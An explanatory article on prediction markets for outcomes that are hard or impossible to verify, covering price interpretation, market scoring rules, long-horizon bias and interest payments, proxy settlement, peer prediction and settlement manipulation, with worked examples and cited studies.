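# Prediction markets for outcomes that are hard or impossible to verify

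## How a prediction market pays for accuracy, and what fails without an outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a question, usually about the future. The standard contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. Kalshi, which holds a federal licence in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, list such contracts on elections, inflation figures, football matches and many other subjects. Once the answer is known, the exchange declares the question yes or no and pays the winning side, a step called resolution.

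Traders do everything before that point in expectation of the payment, so these markets have mostly kept to questions that somebody can settle soon and cheaply. Many of the questions people most want forecast can't be settled that way. Economists and computer scientists have proposed various substitutes for the missing outcome, from checking a few randomly chosen questions to paying forecasters based on each other's forecasts. Each substitute has to replace something that the ordinary contract provides automatically.

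### Contracts and prices

Suppose a yes contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the chance of yes is 70%. She expects each contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 50% is willing to sell to her. The price settles where buying and selling balance, somewhere within the range of the traders' estimates.

In 2004 the economist Charles Manski objected that no theory justified reading a prediction market's price as a probability. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) sets out his argument and then answers it. In Manski's model, traders care only about their average winnings, and each stakes all her money. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three yes contracts but lets a seller, who must put up 67 cents per contract, cover only one and a half. Buying and selling balance only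 if there are two sellers for every buyer, which means that two thirds of the traders think the chance is below 33%. The average belief could then lie anywhere from about 11% to about 55%, under the bounds that *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) quotes from Manski.

The main reason a market's price usually stays close to traders' average belief is that real traders rarely stake everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the price equals the average belief exactly if traders value each doubling of their wealth equally and rich traders hold the same beliefs, on average, as poor ones. Under other common assumptions about risk, and with moderate disagreement, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief.

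Prices on live exchanges fit this pattern well in the middle of the range but less well at the ends, so a price of 60 cents is a fair estimate of a 60% chance, while a price of 3 cents is less trustworthy. Bürgi and colleagues examined over 300,000 prices on Kalshi and found that they were good predictors and improved as a market neared its close, yet people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. People who bet on horses show the same preference for outsiders, known as the favourite–longshot bias. The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used records of 588 million trades and found a loss of 19.3 cents per dollar on contracts under 10 cents, but the margin of error included zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally, the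 loss became a gain of 4.1 cents.

### Scoring rules, and one trade worked through

An ordinary market needs at least two people who disagree and care enough to bet. An obscure question may attract only one person willing to bet, or none, so a sponsor who wants a forecast has to pay for it directly. She can use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a payment.

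Some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the sponsor pays $1 times the probability the forecaster put on the answer that turned out right. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects 0.7 × 70 cents plus 0.3 × 30 cents, or 58 cents. If she reports 100%, she expects 70 cents, so she exaggerates. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the most by reporting the probability she believes. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability she put on the actual answer, is one example.

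Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned the scoring rule into a market. There is one current forecast, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of her new forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced, so she earns money only by improving on it. This arrangement is a market scoring rule, and in its logarithmic form the payoff is

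payoff = b × ln (new probability of the actual answer ÷ old probability of the actual answer)

where ln is the natural logarithm and b, the liquidity parameter, sets how much money it takes to move the forecast. With b at 100 (in dollars) and the forecast standing at 50%, a trader who moves it to 70% earns 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), about $33.6, if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the relevant probabilities are 30% and 50%, and she loses about $51.1. Believing 70%, she expects 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, which is about $8.2. She can do no better by moving the forecast anywhere else:

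| Moves the forecast from 50% to | If yes | If no | Her expected profit, believing 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | +$18.2 | −$22.3 | +$6.1 |
| 70% | +$33.6 | −$51.1 | +$8.2 |
| 80% | +$47.0 | −$91.6 | +$5.4 |
| 90% | +$58.8 | −$160.9 | −$7.1 |

The trader can make the same trade by buying contracts from an automated dealer that prices them with the cost formula in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012). She pays $51.1 for about 84.7 yes contracts, and the price rises from 50 to 70 cents as she buys. If the answer is yes, the contracts pay $84.7, a profit of $33.6. If it is no, she loses the $51.1.

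The sponsor's bill stays modest however many people trade, because each trader in effect pays off the previous one. Hanson shows that the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the market starts at 50% with b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, about $69.3, and only if the traders end up certain and right.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that a trader moves the price exactly to her own belief if she is risk-neutral, caring only about her average winnings, and myopic, thinking only about the current trade. A risk-averse trader stops before the price reaches her belief, and one who plans ahead might push the price the wrong way so that she can profit later by trading against the error.

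### Four ways for the outcome to go missing

To resolve a market, someone has to find out the ground truth, meaning the real answer to the question, whether or not anyone can observe it. Sometimes this is possible but expensive. For example, whether a published experiment would give the same result again is a factual question, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) lists the replicability of experiments among the subjects on which prediction markets have shown promise. But someone has to rerun the experiment before the traders can be paid, so a funder with a thousand papers and the budget for thirty replications can settle only thirty contracts.

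Delay is a different problem. A contract on whether the sea will have risen by a metre by 2100 may be easy to settle then, but most of the people trading it today will be dead. In the meantime, it ties up their money. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) note in *Self-Resolving Information Markets* that traders' attention also wanders, which leaves few people to trade with.

People can also disagree about the answer to a question when everybody can see what happened. When the United States and Iran announced an agreement in June 2026, Polymarket had hosted more than $345 million of trading on whether and when they would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contract required a mutual commitment to a permanent end to military operations and excluded agreements that were explicitly temporary. The memorandum declared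 an immediate and permanent end to military operations but also had language suggesting that it was temporary, as Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* recounts. Each side could therefore quote the text, and more time or money would not have produced another fact to settle the dispute.

Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, collect more cases. One is a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, where the dispute was over a jacket with patch pockets. Another is a contract on whether an American strike had destroyed the Iranian nuclear site at Fordow. The two countries gave different accounts. Part of the disagreement could be over what counts as "destroyed", but most of it is over an ordinary fact that no neutral party could get access to check.

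The hardest questions are those whose answer nobody could ever observe. If a city council rejects a congestion charge, for example, nobody can observe how much traffic the charge would have removed. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams give the example of whether Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 had Russia not interfered. The claim that she would have won may well be true or false, but an exchange could never settle it.

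A market can partly solve this problem if it opens before the decision. The exchange lists contracts on traffic levels that count only if the council adopts the charge, and it returns everyone's stake if the council does not. Traders have reason to estimate carefully while adoption is still possible, but after the decision they can no longer trade on the option that was not chosen. Even before the decision, prices can mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. A contract on deaths given the measure would then trade higher than one on deaths without it, even if the measure saves lives, because the prices would reflect the circumstances in which governments act and obscure the measure's effect.

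### Betting against the crowd

Suppose the trader who believes 70% enters a market where everyone else has pushed the price down to 20%. With b still at 100, she can move it up to 70% by paying about $98.1 for some 223 yes contracts. Her expected profit is about $58.3, seven times what she expected when the crowd stood at 50%, and she does not need to persuade anyone. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that in ordinary markets, an informed trader stands to gain more the further off the price is when she arrives, because the outcome will eventually show that she was right.

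Suppose instead that no event settles the market, and each contract pays the closing price. The trader buys her 223 contracts as before, the others push the price back to 20%, and her contracts pay about $44.7. She has lost $53.4, though nobody has shown that she was wrong. If she foresees this, she will leave the price where it is, and so will the next person with the same information.

John Maynard Keynes described this problem among professional investors in *The General Theory* in 1936. He wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. He compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Because the other competitors are guessing too, a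 sensible competitor tries to predict "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", rather than picking the faces that she or most people actually find prettiest. Economists call any such situation a beauty contest.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think the worry can be overdone. They point to stock markets, where prices follow company fundamentals much of the time even though no closing event ever reveals a share's correct value. This reply is fair only up to a point, because a contract on an unobservable question has no dividend. A share can pay dividends, and an underpriced company may attract a buyer, so a patient shareholder gets a return that doesn't depend on other investors' mood.

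### Signals and equilibria

In a simple example, all traders assign a 50% probability to "yes" on a yes/no question before learning anything private. This shared starting probability is called the common prior. Each trader then receives a signal, a piece of private information about the answer. Here the signal is either "yes" or "no", and it is right 70% of the time. Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's signal being right doesn't change the probability that another's is right.

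A trader who sees "yes" therefore believes 70%, and in an ordinary market she makes the trade worked out above. The next trader finds the price at 70% and can infer what the first one saw. If her signal is also "yes", the two together justify about 84.5%. If it is "no", the signals cancel and she moves the price back to 50%. No trader gains by withholding signals of this kind, so the price incorporates them one after another. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how traders in a standard market all rush to reveal what they know.

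Suppose next that nobody will ever learn the answer. The sponsor asks each trader to report yes or no and pays $1 if the report matches that of another trader chosen at random. If a trader saw "yes", there is a 58% chance that the other trader did too (0.7 × 0.7 for the case where the answer is yes, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the case where it is no). So if the others are honest, she earns 58 cents on average by reporting honestly and 42 cents by lying. This is a truthful equilibrium, meaning that honest reporting is each person's best choice as long as the others are honest.

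If all the traders say "yes" regardless of what they saw, each collects the full dollar every time, and anyone who says "no" alone gets nothing. This is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their report alone, but it is an uninformative one, because the reports don't depend on what the traders know. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that this simple payment rule allows both kinds of equilibrium. In the example, the uninformative equilibrium pays each trader 42 cents more than the informative one, and the sponsor learns nothing.

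We can't tell from arithmetic alone which equilibrium people will reach. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well if both had chosen it. Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that people converge on because it stands out. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that in a market with no outcome, the question itself stands out, so traders will answer it at face value and expect others to do the same. That is plausible for strangers with nothing else in common. But a headline or a well-known poll can stand out just as much, and a trader who expects the others to follow the poll does best to follow it too.

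## Paying traders to wait for a distant outcome

If the answer to a question will come out in ten years, a trader has less need to guess what other traders are following. She can bet on what she believes, wait, and collect if she is right. But the exchange holds her money while she waits, so she loses the interest she could have earned elsewhere, which economists call the opportunity cost of the bet. Over a long wait, that lost interest can exceed anything she might gain by correcting a wrong price.

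### How waiting distorts the price

In a savings account that pays 5% a year, 61 cents grows to about $1 in ten years. A guaranteed dollar in ten years is therefore worth about 61 cents today, and nobody with access to the account should pay more for it.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a particular dam fails within ten years, and "yes" trades at 6 cents although the risk is really 3%. An engineer who knows this can correct the price only by buying "no" at 94 cents. She can expect 97 cents back on average, a gain of about 3% over the decade, while the savings account would have paid her 63%. Even if she were certain that the dam would hold, she would make only 6%. She would buy "no" only if it cost less than 59.5 cents, which would put "yes" above 40 cents, and she would buy "yes" only below 2 cents. She therefore has no reason to trade while "yes" is between 2 and 40 cents.

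Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out the general condition. Let p be the price of "yes", q the trader's own probability, and g the amount to which a dollar would grow elsewhere before the market resolves (1.63 in the example). A trader who cares only about her average winnings

- buys "yes" only if q > g × p
- buys "no" only if 1 − q > g × (1 − p)

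and otherwise stays out.

The range of beliefs at which a trader buys neither side is lopsided around the price. Suppose "yes" costs 80 cents and g is 1.1, roughly two years at 5%. A trader will buy "yes" only if she puts the chance above 88%, eight points over the price. She will buy "no" if she puts it below 78%, only two points under the price, because "no" costs 20 cents and ties up much less money. For most plausible spreads of belief, the wait therefore deters more buyers of "yes" than buyers of "no", and the price of "yes" falls. The reverse happens when "yes" costs 20 cents, so a long wait pushes both high and low prices towards 50 cents.

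Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), attributes the bias to the same difference in money at risk, and adds that the opportunity cost reduces trading by keeping people out of the market. With the dam contract, for example, no profit-seeking trader would pay more than 61 cents for either "yes" or "no", whatever they believed about the dam. Each new contract needs a buyer for each side, and the two prices add up to a dollar, so these traders could create contracts only when "yes" was priced between 39 and 61 cents.

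### What happened on a real exchange

Real markets have done better than that, though they err in the direction the theory predicts. Page and Clemen studied about 513,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an Irish exchange that closed in 2013. Nearly all of these markets had lasted more than a month. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

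Prices very close to zero or $1 were about right. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that nobody would trade at those prices with a year to go. Page and Clemen suspect that some of the traders who remained enjoyed gambling or wanted to use the price to send a message to outsiders.

A simple strategy to exploit the bias, buying above 50 cents and selling below it, returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. The gain disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. That rate is high, but some people are that impatient, and a regular bettor may want her stake back for the next bet.

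Traders also know less about distant events, which could be part of the explanation. But ignorance alone shouldn't produce the pattern, because people who know very little can still set prices so that one in five contracts trading at 20 cents pays out.

It is also hard to keep traders interested in a distant outcome. Antweiler observes that contracts typically trade for weeks and rarely for more than a year, but how far interest fades depends on the subject. By August 2026, about two years before the Democrats choose their next presidential candidate, people had traded nearly $1.3 billion on the nomination on Polymarket and $194 million on Kalshi (Evans 2026, *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets*). Political news keeps moving those prices, so a trader can take a profit and leave long before 2028, whereas a contract on the sea level in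 2100 offers few such chances.

### Interest on the money at stake

The obvious remedy is for the exchange to pay interest on the money it holds. In the dam example, the buyer of "yes" puts in 6 cents and the buyer of "no" puts in 94 cents, so a dollar backs each pair of contracts. Suppose the exchange puts that dollar in the savings account and gives the winner the balance, which is $1.63 after ten years. The engineer now expects 97% of $1.63, or $1.58, if she spends 94 cents on "no", compared with $1.53 if she saves the 94 cents herself. She buys, and so does anyone else who thinks the risk is below 6%. In the two conditions above, g now multiplies both sides and cancels.

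The large exchanges instead pay interest on a position's current value. In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying eligible users in the United States 3.50% a year on cash and open positions if their balance averaged at least $250 over the month. It values positions every night at the last traded price. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi started paying interest in October 2024, and it moves with the Federal Reserve's rate.

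Polymarket was paying 4.00% a year on positions, but only in markets it selects. In March 2026 its list had 13 entries, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Polymarket funds the payments from its own treasury and says they are meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate". A trader with $20,400 in eligible positions earns about 9 cents an hour.

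The engineer earns less from interest on market value than from interest on the full dollar. If "no" stays at 94 cents for ten years and earns 5%, she earns 59 cents in interest. With the average payout of 97 cents, she has $1.56, which is 3 cents more than the savings account would give her. If bad news about the dam halves the price of "no", her interest also halves, even though she paid 94 cents for the bet. Both exchanges can also change their rates at any time, which matters much more to someone buying a ten-year contract than to someone betting on next month's inflation figure.

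A bank's rate of interest may also be too low to persuade traders to wait. Intrade paid that rate on balances over $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found the bias. This may be partly because smaller accounts earned no interest. But the traders best able to correct a price also have better uses for their money. A trader who makes 2% on each bet earns more than 10% from five bets in a row, and she gives up that return by keeping her money in one long contract.

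Antweiler proposes that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. A person who would otherwise own shares then gives up much less return by betting. The operator could do this by pricing the contracts in shares of an index fund, so that "no" costs 0.94 of a share and the winner receives a whole share.

Paying traders in shares creates a new distortion if the event affects the stock market. Suppose a depression has a 10% chance of happening, and a share will be worth $100 if it happens and $200 if it doesn't. A contract that pays one share if the depression happens is worth $10 on average, while a share is worth $190 on average. The contract should therefore trade at about 0.053 of a share, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will think a depression is about half as likely as it is. Contracts backed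 by government bonds would mostly avoid this problem, but they would appeal less to people who prefer shares.

### A test with simulated traders

Exchange records can't yet show whether interest improves long-range prices, because too few long markets have opened and resolved since the exchanges began paying it. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated such markets instead. The instructions described ten participants, ten rounds of trading and an event that would resolve in two years in half of the sessions and in four days in the other half. The participants were all copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, so the simulation involved no real waiting.

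Each simulated trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws that hinted at the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Maresca told half the traders that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that theirs was medium. Cautious traders had hardly touched the market in pilot runs, so the main experiment left them out. After the last round, the traders could invest their remaining cash. Over two years a safe asset paid 8%, and a risky one was expected to pay 20%. Half the sessions of each length also paid interest at the safe rate on the market value of contracts. There were 100 sessions of each kind:

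| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Value of trades per session | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |
| Final gap between best buying and selling offers, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

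When traders earned no interest, the longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points, and Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the bias.

The price result depends on using the last trade as the market's price, as Kalshi does. When the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers was used instead, the effect of the longer horizon on the final price fell to 0.40 points, and neither that effect nor the benefit of interest was still statistically significant. The comparison with Intrade is also weaker than it looks, because the experiment used only events with a 5% or 95% chance, and the Intrade errors were smaller near the extremes.

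The effect on participation was far larger and clearer, but less surprising, because the instructions told the traders to maximise their final wealth and they put their money where it would earn a return. They had no other bets to make and no taste for gambling, the two factors that Page and Clemen thought might explain why Intrade's interest payments hadn't removed the bias. Their attention couldn't fade either, since the program asked each of them for a decision in every round.

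### Play money

An exchange can use points instead of dollars so that traders don't lose interest on their money while they wait. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams review the evidence on whether this makes forecasts worse. One comparison from 2004 found no difference in accuracy, and another from 2006 found real money slightly better. A third, from 2012, attributed the disagreement to subject matter and found no difference for politics and sports. But election and football results arrive much sooner than the outcome of a ten-year forecast, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether people would still care about their points a decade later.

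Locking up points can also mean giving up other trades. A trader with 1,000 points who wants to climb the leaderboard won't lock up 940 of them in the dam contract if she could use them on next month's election. The operator can lend her more points without spending money, but it is harder to keep her returning to a question on which nothing may happen for years.

### A chain of one-year markets

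Another approach is for the sponsor to run a chain of one-year markets, so that no trader has to wait more than a year. This year's contract pays the price of next year's contract on the same question. Next year's contract pays the price of the following year's, and so on to the tenth, which pays $1 or nothing depending on whether the dam has failed. The owner of an ordinary ten-year contract can also sell it after a year, but only if she finds a buyer, whereas a contract in the chain is guaranteed to pay out by then.

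The chain works if the traders in each year use everything known by then. In the earlier example, traders share a 50% prior and each signal is right 70% of the time. A trader in this year's market sees "yes". If next year's traders will know her signal and one more, she expects their price to be 84.5 cents with probability 58% and 50 cents otherwise. That averages 70 cents, which is what a contract on the truth would be worth to her. The same reasoning holds at every later link, so this year's price matches the probability of the final event, even though this year's traders leave long before the outcome is known.

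If next year's traders instead ignore what she knew and start again from 50%, their price will be 70 cents with probability 58% and 30 cents otherwise. She then expects their price to be about 53 cents on average, so she will stop buying when today's price reaches that level. Today's price leaves out most of her information, even though it is as good as before.

The final payment limits such errors because it depends on the true outcome, and a market that settles on its own closing price has no such payment. Traders in year ten should not overpay for a contract on the dam, so traders in year nine should not expect them to, and so on back to the present. This argument works only if today's traders trust nine later groups of strangers to reason the same way.

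An error in a later price that could go either way makes earlier bets riskier but doesn't change what they pay on average. A predictable error is worse because it carries back into earlier prices. If everyone expects a campaign group to hold the price in year six 10 cents too high, traders in year five will pay 10 cents too much because they expect to get it back in year six. Traders in year four will then do the same, and so on back to this year's market. They may all know the right probability and still have no reason to trade on it.

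A trader could also cause the error deliberately to make a profit. Suppose she owns 1,000 contracts in one year's market and pushes the next year's price from 50 to 60 cents just before the exchange uses it to settle them. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100, the push costs her about $2 on average if the true probability is 50% and nobody manipulates later prices. Her contracts gain $100. The exchange can make this harder by averaging prices over several weeks, or by reading the price at a random moment, so that other traders have time to profit by pushing it back.

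The chain doesn't get rid of discounting either. If next year's price will be 3 cents, this year's can be as high as 7.6 cents before buying "no" beats a savings account at 5%. If next year's price will be 7.6 cents, this year's can be 12. Over ten links, the possible error grows until "yes" can trade at 40 cents, as in the single ten-year contract. The sponsor therefore still has to pay interest, but she only has to promise it for one year at a time. She could also end the chain early and pay the last traders according to an expert panel's verdict, though that verdict is only a proxy for the truth.

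## Settling on a measurable proxy

A proxy is an observable quantity that an exchange uses to settle a question in place of the ground truth. It can be an expert panel's verdict, an early indicator, an official statistic or the price in another market. A proxy can shorten a long wait or settle a question whose true answer nobody will ever observe. But the contract pays on the proxy, so traders will forecast it, and the sponsor then has to work out what their forecast implies about her original question.

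### The gap between the proxy and the target

Suppose a city wants to know whether a tutoring programme for seven-year-olds will raise their earnings as adults. Earnings data will take decades to arrive, so the exchange settles the contract on whether the children's reading scores rise by ten points within two years. If scores rise that much 80% of the time when the programme will raise earnings, and 10% of the time when it won't, the proxy has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

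A trader who is 90% sure that the programme will raise earnings puts the chance of a "yes" on reading scores at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. If the contract costs 80 cents, she will sell it, even though she thinks the programme is more than 80% likely to raise earnings.

Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

price = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

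gap between the price and p = (1 − p) × f − p × m

| Probability that earnings will rise | Price of the contract on scores | Gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17 cents | +7 |
| 30% | 31 cents | +1 |
| 50% | 45 cents | −5 |
| 70% | 59 cents | −11 |
| 90% | 73 cents | −17 |

Even traders who are certain about earnings will not take the price below 10 cents or above 80.

Traders also earn less for their information when a contract settles on a noisy proxy. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100, a trader whose "yes" signal raises her estimate from 50% to 70% expects to earn about $8.20 on a contract that settles on the truth. On the reading-score contract, the same signal lets her move the price from 45 to 59 cents, and she expects to earn only about $3.90. The sponsor can roughly restore her reward by doubling b, but this also doubles the most the sponsor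 can lose.

Traders can profit by studying only the proxy. Suppose a teacher discovers that schools are drilling pupils for the reading test, so that the false-positive rate is really 50%. If she still thinks earnings have an even chance of rising, she will push the price from 45 to 65 cents. The city sees the forecast jump although nobody has learned anything about earnings.

### When a noisy proxy still rewards honesty

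Some proxies contain a lot of noise and still give forecasters a reason to be honest. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out the condition for a sponsor who pays forecasters with a scoring rule. Their main example is the quadratic rule:

score = 1 − (report − proxy)²

The proxy here can be any number from 0 to 1, such as a panel's estimate of the probability. Witkowski and colleagues call it unbiased if it equals the true probability on average, whatever that probability is. They prove that under the quadratic rule, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability, and strictly worse by reporting anything else, if and only if the proxy is unbiased. The reason is visible in her expected score:

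expected score = 1 − (report − average of the proxy)² − variance of the proxy

The proxy's variance lowers the forecaster's expected score, but she can control only how close her report is to the proxy's average. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and a panel will announce either 50% or 90% with equal probability. A report of 70% has an expected score of 0.96, while 60% and 80% each have 0.95. She should report 70% even though the panel will never announce that number. If the panel's announcements averaged 60% instead, she should report 60%.

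The result extends to some other scoring rules. If a rule rewards people for reporting the median of a quantity, for example, the proxy's median must equal the true probability. The logarithmic rule also works with an unbiased proxy if the sponsor weights the yes and no payments by the proxy, so that a proxy of 0.7 pays 70% of the yes amount plus 30% of the no amount.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows how the proxy behaves. Witkowski and colleagues point out that she can exploit a bias only if she knows about it, which they think is perhaps unlikely. That is more reassuring when the bias is slight and obscure than when anybody can look it up, as with the reading scores.

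A yes/no proxy that errs equally often in both directions still biases probabilities toward 50%. If the test in the tutoring example were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, a 90% chance of higher earnings would become an 82% chance of higher scores, and a 10% chance would become 18%. The errors cancel only at 50%. A yes/no proxy with fixed error rates is unbiased at every probability only if it never errs.

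### Correcting for known error rates

If the sponsor knows the error rates, she can solve the price formula for the probability she wants:

p = (price − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

For the reading-score contract, a price of 73 cents implies a (0.73 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 90%, probability that earnings will rise. She could instead build the correction into the payoff, so that the contract pays about $1.29 if scores rise and charges the holder about 14 cents if they don't. At a 73% chance of higher scores, the contract would be worth 90 cents on average, so its price would match the probability that earnings will rise. The same two numbers, 1.29 and −0.14, also make an unbiased proxy for the quadratic rule, although they fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

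The correction enlarges every other error in the price. In this example, a mispricing of one cent becomes an error of 1.4 percentage points. If the test's false positive and false negative rates were both 40%, it would become five points. If the two rates add up to 100%, the price contains no information about the true outcome.

The sponsor also has to use the same error rates as the traders. If traders think the false-negative rate is 30% and put a 90% probability on the earnings outcome, the price will be 64 cents. A sponsor who assumes a 20% false-negative rate will convert that price to a probability of 77%. A price above 80 cents would give her a probability above 100%, a clear sign that traders disagree with her about the test or know something about the scores.

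She can measure the error rates if she has records of both reading scores and adult earnings for earlier children. Those rates may change once people stand to gain or lose money on the scores, as the teacher's discovery shows. If nobody ever observes the answer to a question, no such records exist, and the sponsor would have to estimate the errors from the forecasters' own reports.

### Using people's judgments as the proxy

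When no physical measurement will do, the sponsor can settle the market on what other people think. Witkowski and colleagues tested this idea with geopolitical forecasts that the Good Judgment Project produced for the American intelligence services. They took the average forecast on each question and moved it further from 50%, because each forecaster usually has only part of the evidence. Their formula turns an average of 70% into 84.5%. Two traders who each put the probability at 70% because of separate "yes" signals would also reach 84.5% by pooling those signals.

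Witkowski and colleagues tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters without knowing how any of the questions had turned out. Their data covered 98 questions and 426 people, from which they compared 210 pairs who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. They estimate that with 30 questions, the proxy identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four or fewer questions, the proxy did slightly better than those scores, presumably because a single outcome is always 0 or 1, so scoring against it favors whoever happened to be more extreme in the right direction.

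This is good evidence that a crowd's average can be used to rank forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that the average can be used to pay them, because nobody in the data earned money for agreeing with the crowd. If the sponsor paid for agreement, forecasters could all earn money by giving the same uninformed answer.

*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (Graefe, 2009) describes an experiment that rewarded traders for predicting other people's judgments. A European research project invited 1,111 experts to take part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's combined answers and can revise their own. The survey asked when various developments in the media industry would happen, such as when electronic books would exceed 20% of all books sold, and 288 experts began the questionnaire.

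Two play-money markets, one with 18 active experts and the other with 20 students, ran for two weeks in the summer of 2007 on five of the survey's questions. None of the traders had taken part in the survey. Each market had 20 contracts, one for each combination of question and period. A contract paid 25 points if the combined survey answer gave its period a 25% chance. The three best traders in each market won €200, €100 and €50.

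Final prices in both markets had a correlation of 0.6 with the survey results. Traders won prizes for matching the survey, so the correlation shows that they could partly guess what the surveyed experts would say. It can't show that either the traders or the surveyed experts were right about the future. The evidence is therefore narrower than Graefe and Weinhardt's conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets* that such markets appear applicable to long-term forecasting. The student traders came almost as close to the survey as the expert traders did, which suggests that guessing it did not take much specialist knowledge.

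Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams describe these contracts as settling on a separate market of experts, but Graefe's account makes clear that both markets settled on the survey. A separate expert market would have needed its own settlement rule. Their two objections also apply to a survey. The sponsor has to run two exercises instead of one, and she must already know who the experts are. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ask why a sponsor who knows this needs a market to find out what the experts think.

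The experts can give their verdict later, when they have more evidence. A contract that pays according to a panel's estimate in 2031 gives the sponsor a forecast today, and traders can update it every day until then. Graefe's experiment did not have this advantage, because the survey and the markets ran at almost the same time.

Even with a later verdict, traders get paid for private information only if the experts will also learn it. If the panel starts from 50% and has only one signal of its own, a trader who believes 70% expects it to announce about 53% on average, so she can't profit from most of what she knows unless she can get it to the panel. She would expect the same average from next year's traders in a chain of markets if they ignored what she knew.

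The form of the verdict also affects the contract's price. If everyone agrees that the chance of yes is 70% and expects no further evidence, a panel that must choose between yes and no will choose yes, so the contract is worth a full dollar rather than 70 cents. The sponsor can avoid this by asking the experts for a probability and paying that fraction of a dollar.

### Moving the number that settles the bet

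People who hold contracts may be able to change the proxy itself. If doing so costs C dollars and raises the chance of a yes by d, it is profitable for anyone with more than C ÷ d yes contracts. Suppose coaching pupils for the reading test costs $50,000 and raises the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points. Someone with more than 200,000 yes contracts would profit from paying for it, even if the coaching did nothing for the pupils' future earnings.

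Manipulating the number that settles a contract is more dangerous than manipulating the contract's price. If someone pushes the price away from the evidence, other traders can profit by pushing it back, and earlier studies found that such attempts faded quickly. But if a trader moves the number that settles the contract, the exchange pays her as though she had forecast it correctly.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of this happening. It studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled each one on two single price readings from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. The contract concerns only the price, which isn't a proxy for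 anything hidden, but a trader can still change the outcome by buying or selling Bitcoin.

Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Relative to the rest of each period, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about 50% higher in the following eight weeks than before the launch. The late surge was 3.9 times as large when the contract was trading near 50 cents and a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas news about Bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect.

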